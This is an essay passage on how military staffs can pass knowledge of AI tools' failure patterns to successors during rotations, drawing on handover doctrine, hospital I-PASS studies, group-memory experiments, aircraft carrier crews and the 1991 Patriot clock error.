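A US Army soldier taking over a post should overlap with their predecessor. According to Rushing (2025), in *Optimizing Army Leader Changeover*, the overlap is usually two weeks, or 30 days for a command. Commanders get longer mainly because they have to account for the unit's property. Soldiers call the overlap the "left seat, right seat" period. The newcomer first watches the predecessor do the job, then does it while the predecessor watches.

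Many handovers are shorter. Replacements do not always arrive on schedule, and appointments connected with the move take up some of the remaining days. Some predecessors have only hours to explain the job, and others leave before the successor arrives. Rushing drew on feedback from 21 soldiers, from sergeants first class to colonels, who described hurried handovers that relied on word of mouth. This sample is too small to show how often this happens across the Army. The U.S. Army's *Army Leader Transitions Handbook* sets out steps from the day a leader learns of a new post through the first 90 days in it, but Rushing argues that current doctrine often assumes better conditions than leaders get.

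The written part of a handover is the *continuity file*, a collection of the procedures, schedules, contacts and reports that the next person will need. Rushing proposes a shared digital folder for each post, topped by a one-page brief that a newcomer can understand without help. The page would list urgent tasks, regular meetings, useful web addresses, and current projects and problems. Rushing found that newcomers get their system accounts and learn the unit's routine as a normal part of arriving, but have to discover the state of unfinished work for themselves. By the same logic, a new staff officer will routinely get a Maven account, but nobody has to explain where Maven goes wrong. Rushing does not mention AI, but a warning about an AI tool would fit under "problems".

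Even a two-week overlap is too short to rely on a tool's errors turning up. If an officer and a successor use a model five times every working day, they will use it 50 times in that period and have a 22 percent chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 200 uses. A 30-day overlap, with about 22 working days, raises the chance to 42 percent. An officer who knows of five such errors can expect to show the successor only about one of them live in two weeks. The successor has to learn the rest from saved examples, so users should start saving them long before they move.

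Naval commanding officers have a stricter procedure. According to the Semper Admin Portal, a guide to military administration, the outgoing and incoming commanders inspect the command together and record defects in safety, readiness and training. The outgoing commander then writes a report for the successor to endorse, and adverse findings go up the chain of command. A staff could do the same on a small scale by having the outgoing and incoming officers run the tool together on cases it is known to get wrong. The successor has a good reason to check carefully, because they will have to deal with any fault the report leaves out.

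### When a whole unit changes over

A commander with authority over both units normally orders a relief in place, according to Armchair General magazine. The outgoing troops are busy packing while the newcomers are still learning the area. The JSOM's *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* tells medics to pass on as much as possible of what their unit has learned, but says the incoming unit still has to confirm it. This is also sound advice for AI tools, because the outgoing unit's warnings may be about an earlier version of the software.

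Analysts could hand over a detector in the same two stages as any other job. For a few days, the newcomers would watch which of the detector's marks the outgoing analysts accept and which they question. Then the newcomers would judge the marks themselves while the outgoing analysts correct their mistakes. The second stage can also pass on some of the tacit knowledge that a written note misses.

The U.S. Army's *Taking the Baton* describes an experiment at one Army center, where a general plans and supervises a detailed two-week transition for every colonel. It traces the approach to deployed units' seat rides and says it seems effective, but the evidence is anecdotal.

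### Starting from scratch in Afghanistan

American agencies working to rebuild Afghanistan kept changing staff for 20 years. In *What We Need to Learn* (2021), the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US watchdog for that effort, wrote that every agency suffered "annual lobotomies as staff constantly rotated out, leaving successors to start from scratch". According to the passage, which Reason's *The Afghanistan Lessons America Refused To Learn* quotes more fully, the successors then made similar mistakes.

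Three years later, SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024) reported that almost everyone who had worked in Afghanistan named personnel problems as one of the most critical issues there, including rapid turnover, too few staff, and poor coordination between soldiers and civilians. According to a summary by PubK Group, turnover kept the State Department and the US Agency for International Development from building institutional knowledge, and SIGAR recommended detailed exit memos for replacements.

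These are the judgments of investigators and of people who were there, and nobody measured how much knowledge a typical departure removed. The effects of turnover were also hard to separate from those of poor preparation. Some of the Defense Department's police advisers had learned about policing from American television shows, so even a perfect handover from one of them might have passed on little of use.

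### What structured handover did in hospitals

The best evidence that a better handover prevents mistakes comes from medicine, where doctors pass patients to one another at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, compared errors at nine hospitals before and after resident doctors adopted a program called I-PASS. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by receiver, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. In the last step, the doctor taking over sums up what the other has said.

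The results covered 10,740 admissions. An adverse event here is an injury that results from medical care.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Nonpreventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 percent. Preventable adverse events fell by 30 percent, or about one fewer for every 71 admissions. The doctors included more of the important information, both in writing and aloud, but the spoken handover took barely longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

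All the hospitals adopted the program, and the researchers did not assign it at random or follow a comparison group over the same months, as the software company Soon points out in *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* Other changes at the hospitals could therefore explain part of the improvement. The steady rate of nonpreventable events is reassuring, because it would probably have fallen too if the patients had been healthier or the researchers had counted less carefully. But only six of the nine hospitals had a significant reduction in errors. The mnemonic was also part of a larger package, so the study cannot show what the five steps would have done alone.

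Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports that in an earlier study of a handover program, errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. This 46 percent drop was twice the percentage drop that Starmer and colleagues found across nine hospitals.

Later research provides stronger evidence that doctors keep using the I-PASS format than that it benefits patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the program began, eight of nine handover elements were still better than before it, but complications such as urinary infections and readmissions had not changed significantly. These have many causes besides poor handovers, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. A 2026 audit at a Sudanese hospital, *Implementation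 of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, also found better handovers, despite shortages and fragmented records.

Doctors do not always follow the I-PASS format without help. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the format's most evident limitation and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 percent. Military staff would have far less practice than doctors, who hand over patients daily, because a given staff post changes hands only every year or two.

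A doctor who takes over a ward in the evening may need the handover information that night, but a staff officer may not need a warning about a rare error for eight months, and could have forgotten it by then. Even a good handover conversation therefore has to produce a written record.

The receiver's summary is the step most worth copying. It takes very little effort, and it lets the departing user check whether the successor has understood a warning too broadly. If the successor says "so I shouldn't trust it with numbers", the departing user can answer that the model handles tables of numbers well and fails only on coordinates in running text.

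### What is left after several handovers

A post with two-year tours has five holders in ten years, so a warning from the first passes through four handovers to reach the fifth. Psychologists have studied what can happen to information passed along this way by replacing the members of laboratory groups one at a time.

*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes the classic experiment, which Jacobs and Campbell ran in 1961. People in a dark room looked at a stationary point of light, which seems to move a few centimeters, and said aloud how far it had moved. At first, most of each group were the experimenters' accomplices, who gave greatly exaggerated estimates, and the real participants tended to go along. The experimenters then replaced one person at a time with a newcomer. The exaggeration lasted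 for about four or five replacements after the last accomplice had left. In a group of three, that is long enough to replace everyone who had sat with an accomplice, so the exaggeration continued among people who had never met one.

The estimates eventually returned to normal, because every newcomer could see the light and was a little less inclined to exaggerate. Habits last longer when people see themselves as holding an office. Zucker repeated the experiment in 1977 and told some participants to treat the group as an organization that continues while its members come and go. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* reports that this strengthened transmission. A military headquarters is such an organization, and it also has ranks and standing orders, so a habit inherited there may well last longer than those in the laboratory.

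Complicated habits are more easily lost. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) describes an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971) in which groups faithfully passed on an effective strategy over several generations but soon dropped a more complicated alternative. A rule such as "check every coordinate" will probably survive more handovers than a rule with three exceptions, even if the exceptions would save time.

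Caldwell and Eve studied what makes people stick with a design they have inherited. Participants built towers from spaghetti and modeling clay, earned more for taller ones, and saw photographs of the two previous towers in their chain. The researchers had started some chains with a square-based design and others with a three-legged one. They falsely told half the participants that their tower would have to pass structural tests before anyone measured it. Participants who expected the tests copied more. Their towers shared 53 percent of their features with the towers they had seen, compared with 39 percent for the others. In their chains, the original design was still recognizable in towers by builders who had never seen it, while in the other chains its influence soon faded.

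People who expected the tests copied the square design about as readily as the three-legged one, although the square design produced shorter towers. Uncertainty about results can therefore preserve bad habits as well as good ones. Similarly, when a staff seldom learns whether its AI tool was right, newcomers have little reason to do things differently from the last person.

### How the reason gets lost

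A group can also keep a good habit and explain it wrongly. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues had groups of four choose between anagrams on red and blue cards, and replaced one member every 12 minutes. A red anagram earned each person 10 cents, while a blue one earned 25 cents but was followed by a wait of one, two or three minutes. An anagram took about a minute to solve, so with a three-minute wait, blue earned each person about 6 cents a minute, compared with 10 for red.

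Under those conditions, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. Members taught newcomers what to choose, sometimes with inaccurate explanations that the observers recorded as "mythology." A newcomer who believed a myth still earned the extra money, as long as the payments stayed the same. If the wait had dropped to one minute, blue would have become the better choice, and someone with a false explanation could not have foreseen that.

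Perhaps more often, people leave out the explanation. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, told participants about an island where purple berries were poisonous to creatures called Glerks. Each participant wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and someone in the next generation learned about the island only from that message. Over four generations, more and more messages simply said not to eat the berries. Agreement that the berries were forbidden rose from 3.5 to 4.3 on a six-point scale, although nobody had forbidden them.

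Warnings also spread to the wrong targets. In one version, the berries were unsafe only for a different group of creatures, the Hibbles, and the Glerk parents were passing on that fact. The share of messages that just told Glerks not to eat the berries, with no explanation, rose from 9 percent in the first generation to 44 percent in the fourth. A warning about one language model could likewise become a ban on another, since GenAI.mil offers several and a hurried predecessor may just write "the model".

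When the first generation of participants learned only that Glerks were "not allowed" to eat the berries, later participants became more likely to add a reason of their own, that the berries were dangerous. A plausible reason in a continuity file therefore doesn't prove that anyone saw the fault.

These experiments exaggerate the loss in some respects. Partington and colleagues' learners could not question their teachers or try a berry, while a successor can call the previous holder of the post and run the tool. But staffs do rely on instructions of this kind. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* quotes Levitt and March's observation that routines make "the lessons, but not the history" available to people who were not there. The officer who told the agent to leave out paragraph numbers could guard against this loss by adding "because on 3 October it invented two of them."

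### Inherited trust and inherited distrust

A successor can inherit too much trust in a tool or too little, and the two mistakes are discovered in different ways. Suppose a predecessor says that a model's translations are fine. The successor keeps using them, so if an update makes the model worse, the successor will receive wrong translations every week and can discover the problem by checking a sample. If one translation in 20 is now wrong and a linguist checks ten a week at random, the linguist has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error within six weeks.

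Inherited distrust is harder to correct when it takes the form of a ban, as with the detector that a staff always switches off in the rain. A rule to check the output is easier to correct because each check also shows whether the rule is still needed. For example, if a model still gets 40 percent of coordinates wrong when it extracts them from running text, the chance of n correct results in a row is 0.6ⁿ, which is about 5 percent for six results and below 1 percent for ten. An officer who has checked ten coordinates since the last update and found no errors therefore has good evidence that the developers fixed the fault.

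A few trials can show that a warning is out of date only if the error was frequent. If the tool is wrong once in 200 uses, ten correct results are almost no evidence that the error has been fixed, and the successor should keep the warning. A ban makes sense when an output is too dangerous to use even after a check, or takes longer to check than to produce by hand. The unit should give any ban a date for trying the tool again.

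### A one-page note

The staff, tool and figures in the example note below are imaginary, and nobody appears to have tested a note like this on a military staff.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Tool and version | Document assistant, version 4.2 |
| Failure pattern | It gives wrong grid coordinates when it takes them from running text. We found 12 errors in 30 cases. |
| Where the warning does not apply | Coordinates copied from tables. We found no errors in 40 cases. |
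| Example | The report put two trucks at 4521 8830. The summary put them at 4512 8830. |
| Why it matters | A patrol or a fire mission could go to the wrong place. |
| Check to make | Compare each coordinate with the original report before the summary leaves the office. Keep using the tool. |
| Last confirmed | 16 November 2026, by the outgoing operations officer (phone number and next post) |
| When to drop the warning | After an update, check ten new coordinates from running text. Drop it if all ten are right. |

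The page ends with three practice cases. For each one, the successor reads the AI tool's saved output, decides whether to accept or check it, and then turns the page over for the answer.

| Original | Tool's summary | Answer on the back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The patrol halted at 3390 7214 and saw smoke near 3405 7260." | Smoke near 3390 7214 | Check. The summary gives the patrol's position instead of the smoke's. |
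| "The bridge at 2718 6043 is closed." | Bridge at 2718 6043 closed | Check. The summary is right, but you could not have known that without looking. |
| A table row: "Fuel point, 5106 4477" | Fuel point at 5106 4477 | Accept. The warning does not cover tables. |

The middle case is included because the tool gets most coordinates right, even when it takes them from running text. A successor who practiced only on failures might expect every such coordinate to be wrong, and stop trusting the note after seeing a few correct ones. The table case discourages the successor from checking everything, a habit a busy officer would soon give up.

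The entry about tables gives a count instead of calling the tool reliable. A tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time could plausibly get forty results in a row right, so the successor might decide to check those coordinates as well for a fire mission.

The practice cases use saved outputs so that they still show the fault after the model changes. They teach the successor about the fault but do not test the current version. A model that still had the fault would get three new coordinates all right 22 percent of the time, so the note specifies testing ten.

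A page has room for two or three failure patterns, chosen by error ratio and the harm an error would do. The rest can go in the continuity file, where the successor can look them up when an output seems odd.

If the two officers overlap, the successor could write the next version of the note during the second week, and the predecessor could correct it before leaving. This would serve the same purpose as the receiver's summary in I-PASS, with the advantage that the corrected version stays in the file. If the predecessor has already left, the successor can call the number on the note and read the warning back.

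## People who stay, and groups that remember who knows what

The successor can see whom to ask from the phone number on a handover note. Experienced colleagues remember many such contacts. In a targeting cell, one analyst may know how the detector behaves in fog, while the others know only to ask her. They can use her knowledge without learning it, as long as she is there.

Psychologists call such a shared system *transactive memory*, which Argote and Ren (2012) describe as a map of who knows what in an organization. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, argue that members must also know different things and habitually send questions and new information to the right person. In a 1995 experiment they describe, groups that had trained together on an electronics assembly task remembered more and worked better than groups whose members had trained separately.

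A group that divides up knowledge saves effort but loses more each time someone leaves. Suppose four analysts know 12 failure patterns between them. Each analyst has to know three patterns if only one person knows each pattern, and six if two people know each pattern and the patterns are spread evenly over all the possible pairs.

| Analysts who leave at once | Patterns lost with one keeper each | Patterns lost with two keepers each |
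| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |

A second keeper is good protection against ordinary postings but no help in a relief in place, when all four go home.

### After one member leaves

Losing a member can harm a group beyond the loss of what that person knew. In a laboratory experiment that Kyle Lewis and colleagues published in 2007, some groups learned to work together and then exchanged one member for a newcomer. These groups tended to keep relying on their old division of knowledge. According to Kush (2016), in *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems*, they assumed that the newcomer would play the same role as the person who had left. They did worse on an assembly task than groups that had stayed together and groups in which everyone was new.

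A staff could easily make this mistake. If an imagery analyst leaves and the replacement is an expert on language models, colleagues may keep bringing doubtful images to the same desk without asking the newcomer about the document assistant, the one tool the newcomer could have warned them about.

The remedy took little effort. When the researchers coached the changed groups to pause and think about what each member knew, the problem disappeared, and those groups outperformed groups that had kept all their members. Reflection might have helped the unchanged groups too, so the result does not show that swapping a member is an advantage.

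Kush tested whether turnover does more harm to groups with a strong memory of who knows what, since their members depend on one another more. In the experiment, 68 groups of three built electronic circuits. Kush varied the groups' training to give them stronger or weaker memories, and replaced a member in some groups. Turnover hurt groups with stronger memories less than the others, contrary to the prediction. Groups with weak memories did worse after turnover unless they changed who did which part of the task.

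The two experiments therefore had conflicting results on whether a good memory of who knows what hurts a group when someone leaves. It can tie the group to an outdated division of labor, but it can also help the group see what a newcomer should do. A third experiment, *Membership change and group cognitive complexity* (2023), found that changing a group's members had no significant effect on how complex its thinking was. All three used short tasks among people who had just met, so none reproduces the loss of someone who has used a tool for two years.

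Still, Lewis's and Kush's results both suggest reconsidering who does what when a new person arrives. A staff could do this in 15 minutes by asking which AI tools the newcomer has used and which errors they have seen, then updating a list of whom to ask about each tool. Kush cites earlier research in which groups built an effective memory of who knew what after simply receiving information about one another's skills. Without that information, people guess; Lewis and Herndon mention an experiment in which people used gender stereotypes to infer what their partners knew. A staff might similarly assume that its youngest officer understands the software.

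### One person to ask, or everyone

Kush, Linda Argote and Brandy Aven also tested whether it matters who talks to whom. They had 109 groups of four solve problems by text message. In some groups everyone could write to everyone, while in others all messages went through one person. Midway through, half the groups lost a randomly chosen member and received a new one.

The hub groups did worse than the fully connected groups when membership was stable, but better when there was turnover. The published version, *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, explains that full connection gives people more direct paths for learning about one another, while a hub makes it clearer how to coordinate, which presumably helps a newcomer fit in.

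A unit that changes people often may therefore benefit from naming one person to take all questions about a tool's errors. In the experiment, it made little difference whether the hub or another member left, but the hub had held that position for only part of a session. A staff officer who has collected everyone's reports for a year would be much harder to replace, so the unit should also name a deputy who sees the same reports.

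### Getting a newcomer's knowledge accepted

Turnover can also bring knowledge into a group, if the group is willing to adopt it. In an experiment published in 2005 by Aimée Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine, a member moved from one group to another and brought along a way of doing the task. A better method spread mainly when the two groups shared an identity, meaning that their members saw themselves as part of one larger group. Without it, a group could reject an improvement because of who offered it.

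In another experiment with a transferred member, Kane (2010), in *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential*, found that a shared identity made more difference when the merits of the new method were hard to see. This matters for AI tools because the merits of a warning about a rare error are also hard to see. Following the warning takes a few minutes every day, while the benefit comes perhaps once a year, as a mistake that did not happen.

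Newcomers from the same service probably have an advantage here over outsiders. Some contractors who worked on Maven told Probasco that government personnel regarded them as "just contractors" or "dirty contractors". Colleagues might pay less attention to a contractor's correct warning than to a sergeant's wrong one. A newcomer can reduce this problem by showing colleagues the benefit, for instance by opening a saved case in which the detector misses the truck.

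### Why aircraft carriers survive constant turnover

US Navy aircraft carriers are the strongest counterexample to the idea that rotation destroys knowledge. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed the USS Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise through training and across the Pacific. Half of a carrier's officers left each year, and one junior officer told the researchers, "As soon as you learn 90% of your job, it's time to move on." Almost the whole crew changed every 40 months or so, and the ship had to prepare for deployment again about every 18 months. If people left at an even rate, about 45 percent of the crew would be new each time.

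Much of what these people had to know was not in any manual. The written procedures listed actions that had led to accidents, but did not explain how to make the whole ship work smoothly. No two carriers were quite alike, and crews learned by trial and error even how to park aircraft on a particular deck. The researchers doubted that anyone in the Navy knew all the tasks involved. Yet the ships launched and recovered aircraft at a high pace with very few accidents.

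Rochlin and colleagues identified three ways the ships kept their knowledge. Chief petty officers, senior enlisted sailors who had often spent many years in one specialty, were in some respects the most important. Few stayed on a single ship, but they moved among similar ships, so a carrier that lost one could expect another who knew the same work. Many officers and some of the crew had also served on other carriers, although in different jobs.

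The third was staggered replacement. Individual tours did not follow the ship's schedule, so people came and went even during a deployment, and newcomers always joined experienced crewmates. A major refit broke this continuity. One of the researchers saw a new carrier leave the shipyard and was struck by how much its crew had to learn before starting serious flight operations. They could not arrange aircraft on the deck effectively, partly because the planning model was at right angles to the real deck. That ship presumably had experienced chiefs too, which suggests that general expertise cannot fully replace knowledge of a particular ship.

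All three depended on constant training. Everyone except the most junior people taught as well as learned. A newly arrived officer rarely had more than a few weeks to learn what others knew about the ship, the job and the people. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, at visibly higher risk.

The researchers thought turnover even had benefits. Newcomers questioned old habits while the chiefs defended them, and their arguments guarded against complacency. People who moved also spread lessons through the fleet, often as "sea stories". But Rochlin and colleagues did not compare these carriers with others that kept their crews longer. They also acknowledged that the Navy often lost improvements that individuals had made before it could make them permanent.

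Good performance also does not prove that the crews retained everything. Before each landing, crews set four machines, which slow the aircraft with cables, to match its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship might listen to the settings. By April 1987 the Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, without losing an aircraft to a reportable setting error. Since the Navy did not record errors that someone corrected in time, nobody knows how many the listeners caught. The ship may have been safe because its people knew their jobs, because they checked one another, or both.

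Those checks worked because the listeners could compare a setting with the correct one. A second officer can check an AI tool's grid coordinates against the original report in the same way. But if the tool's summary leaves out a sentence, a second reader who sees only the summary will not notice. Carrier crews also made 600 to 1,000 settings on a busy day, so newcomers learned the task quickly. The carriers are therefore much better evidence that an organization can retain knowledge it uses often than that it can remember a fault that appears once a year.

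### What a staff with AI tools has in common with a carrier

Ordinary postings stagger the replacement of staff to some extent, as on the carrier. If a cell of four has evenly spaced tours of 24 months, one person changes every six months, and each newcomer joins colleagues who have served for 6, 12 and 18 months. If two of the four change every summer, the newcomers join two colleagues who have each served for only 12 months. A relief in place leaves no overlap once the outgoing unit departs. A commander could preserve some by sending two of the incoming analysts a month early or keeping two of the outgoing ones a month longer.

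Staffs are also increasingly likely to receive people who have used the same tools elsewhere. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The software's local faults will still be unfamiliar to these newcomers, though, as on the new carrier.

An equivalent of the chief petty officers is harder to find, because nobody has used these tools for many years. The closest is a sergeant with 15 years in imagery analysis, who may not know when a detector tends to fail but can recognize a truck and will see when the detector has marked one wrongly. That skill remains useful after software updates, so units should value it even in people who are slow to learn the new tool.

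Most staffs seem to lack regular retraining. An exception is the 18th Airborne Corps, which timed its exercises to match Maven's 90-day development cycle. Soldiers started with simple simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets, so they repeatedly tried the current version under realistic conditions. Training elsewhere is much thinner. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described a "lunch and learn" session every other week as its biggest success in AI training "by far", according to DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*. Hundreds of people join, out of more than a million in the Army. A session for the whole Army can hardly cover what each headquarters has learned about its own detector.

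### Who could be the keeper

A staff that cannot copy the whole carrier system can still look for someone who will stay longer than the posting cycle, or at least leave at a different time from everyone else. Four kinds of people could plausibly fill this role, and each has a different weakness.

| Possible keeper | What they are likely to know best | How the unit is likely to lose them |
| --- | --- | --- |
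| Warrant officer | A technical field, such as maintenance or imagery | A new posting or retirement |
| Civilian employee | The unit's own data and past problems | Staff cuts or a better-paid job |
| Reservist | Similar software from a civilian job | The end of a period of active duty |
| Vendor engineer | How the tool works and what other units report | The end of a contract or a move to another customer |

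Warrant officers are technical specialists who rank between sergeants and commissioned officers. They are most like the Navy's chiefs, because they usually stay in one field when they change units. Their next unit can use what they know, but they are no more likely than the chiefs to stay in the same place.

Civilian employees do not move with the posting cycle, so they are well placed to keep local knowledge and could tell each new officer why a warning exists. But the Department of Defense announced in February 2025 that it expected to cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent. The share of knowledge lost could be larger. If people leave voluntarily, those who understand AI tools may be among the first to go because other employers want them. A unit that relies on one civilian also loses everything that person knows about its tools if that job is cut.

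Reservists may spend years in the same unit and use newer software in their civilian work. But one weekend a month and two weeks a year comes to about 38 days of duty, or nine to ten per 90-day cycle. That is too little time to learn a new version well before developers replace it. Reserve units are also less stable than they seem, as Lippiatt and Polich found by counting how many of the soldiers on a deployment were new. Reservists are probably more useful as advisers whom a unit can call, or as testers who try each new version on a fixed set of cases.

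Keeping one person in place can also make a unit complacent, as Rochlin and colleagues thought stability and routine did to civilian organizations. March's argument for moderate turnover also applies, since newcomers can expose outdated rules. The unit could ask each newcomer to retest a few of the keeper's warnings, which would also teach the newcomer what those warnings mean.

### Engineers from the vendor

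The engineers who worked with the 18th Airborne Corps did much of what a good keeper would do. During an exercise, Probasco watched several of them work beside soldiers and marines, teaching the system and noting what the troops found useful or frustrating. Engineers from Palantir, which supplies Maven's user interface, worked with the corps at its home base and on several deployments abroad. They thought being close to users helped them improve the software faster and more effectively.

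Unlike others who keep warnings, an engineer can have the fault repaired. In the 90-day cycle, the next exercise would show whether the repair had worked. Once a fault is repaired, successors don't need to be warned about it. The engineer may also know that three other units have reported the same error, and can tell a new analyst that the fault isn't in the analyst's own data.

There are far too few engineers for this to work everywhere. If each could support 50 people, the more than 100,000 Maven users Harper reported would need over 2,000 engineers. The makers of language models seem to offer even less support. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a former senior military official said these companies cannot give units the in-depth support they need to understand when the tools work. The official guessed that "only one or two" of the companies'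 people, if any, were on site to help daily users.

Without people on site, the companies may not know what users are doing, and they cannot warn users how a tool fails at a task they do not know about. In the same article, an official at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the company had not confirmed that its model was reliable for compiling lists of targets. The company learned only afterward that the military had used its tools to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026.

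When a vendor wants the next contract, its engineers also have good reason to repair a fault the customer has noticed, but less reason to point out one the customer has missed. This does not make them dishonest. Several companies working on Maven accepted financial losses, and Probasco heard much evidence of a sense of mission. But a company can stop paying for support that no contract requires, so a unit should keep its own copy of what the engineers learn. It should also have someone else test the tool for faults, as the corps did with an outside contractor.

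A unit can also lose knowledge of how its AI tools fail when a contract ends. At least 21 companies contributed to Maven, and the contractor that coordinated them sometimes replaced one with another. When the company that made an algorithm leaves the program, so do the people who know what pictures it was trained on. The unit then loses the only people who could explain why the algorithm fails in snow, for example, even if all its soldiers stay.

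A political dispute can have the same effect on a much larger scale. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), published in October, said it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement and cited reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. When such a replacement succeeds, everyone who used the old model loses part of their reliance knowledge at once, even if no one changes posts.

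European defense ministries are trying to depend less on American technology, and on Palantir in particular, according to *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026). Staffs that switched would need time to learn the new system's errors. They could shorten that time by running both systems on the same cases for a few months and recording where the answers differ.

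### Who knows the limits of a home-built tool

Some units now build their own tools, so they have no vendor engineer who knows them. An intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division, whose paratroopers must be able to deploy anywhere within 18 hours, has used several such tools since October 2025. Warrant Officer Charles Davis, the battalion's chief maintenance officer, built them in Maven. They combine data on people, equipment and property into what the battalion's executive officer called a "live snapshot", which helps commanders see how ready the unit is to deploy.

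Davis had never used Maven before 2025, DefenseScoop reports. His knowledge of maintenance and its records probably qualified him to judge the tools' output. In a hypothetical case, a truck might appear ready because mechanics enter its defects only on Fridays. A maintenance officer would know to distrust Thursday's count of ready trucks, but Palantir's engineers would not, because the software would be working as designed.

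The tools have started to spread to the brigade, the next level up. Good ideas should be shared this way, but a screen is easier to pass on than its maker's doubts about it. A brigade officer who sees a readiness figure of 92 percent for the trucks may never have met Davis. When Davis moves on, people in the battalion will at least remember whom to call, but those at the brigade may not know there was anyone to ask.

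Army headquarters cannot easily fill this gap. It took another soldier-made tool, VECTOR, offline for a review of security and governance requirements. VECTOR was advertised as using historical promotion data to help soldiers prepare for evaluation boards, but officials said it did not have access to the sensitive records it was supposed to use. Soldiers who relied on it could have misjudged their chances, and its answers might not have revealed the problem. Security reviewers can find out what data a tool reads, but they are less likely to notice that the data are out of date every Thursday.

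Garciga said that the Army's size makes it hard to catch duplicated efforts. Duplication also makes it harder for people to know when to rely on a tool. If two battalions build similar readiness tools with different faults, an officer who moves from one battalion to the other may apply the old tool's warnings to the new tool and miss the new tool's own faults. Each tool should therefore show its current maintainer's name and its known limits on the same screen as its results.

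A unit can find out how much it depends on a tool's maker before the maker leaves the unit. When the maker next takes two weeks' leave, a colleague could take over the tool and write down every question that nobody else can answer. The maker would then have months after returning to answer them.

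## Shared error logs

An *error log* is a shared record of cases in which an AI tool was wrong. Its first entries could be the questions that nobody else can answer when the tool's maker goes on leave. The log stays with the unit when people move. It also collects odd outputs that different people have seen, so a reader can spot a pattern in them.

A log helps next year's analyst only if users notice errors and report them. Someone also has to group the reports into failure patterns and check that the patterns are real. A warning about each pattern then has to reach the next user when it applies, and someone has to withdraw it once the tool has changed. In February 1991 the US Army issued a warning ten days after the first report of a fault, but the warning was too vague to use.

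### The Patriot clock error

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to a rounding error.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds to predict where a missile would be next. It could hold only 24 binary digits, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, and the error grew for as long as the computer ran. A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles an hour, so even a small timing error moved the *range gate*, the patch of sky where the radar looked for the missile.

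| Hours since the last restart | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 meters |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 meters |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 meters |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 meters |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 meters |

The Army had designed Patriot to move around Europe and run for only a few hours at each stop. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place and could run for days. Portable data recorders might have revealed the drift, but American commanders did not use them because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February their data showed the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours.

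The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, confirmed the fault and released a correction on 16 February. Its officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They never used the data to calculate how long a battery could safely run. Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20 percent shift after 8 hours implies a limit of 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

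The office sent users a warning on 21 February. The table compares GAO's description of the warning with what the office could have written from the data it already had.

| Question | Warning of 21 February | Possible warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When does the fault appear? | After "very long run times" | The range gate shifts 20 percent after 8 hours. After about 20 hours, the system cannot track a Scud. |
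| What happens? | The target could be off-center. | The radar looks in the wrong place and the battery does not fire. |
| What should the crew do? | Expect a software change. | Restart every few hours, which takes 60 to 90 seconds. |
| When does the warning end? | No condition | When this battery has the new software |

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army had needed time to arrange transport. A restart would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might not have saved the soldiers, since some analysts later doubted that Patriot had hit any Scuds.

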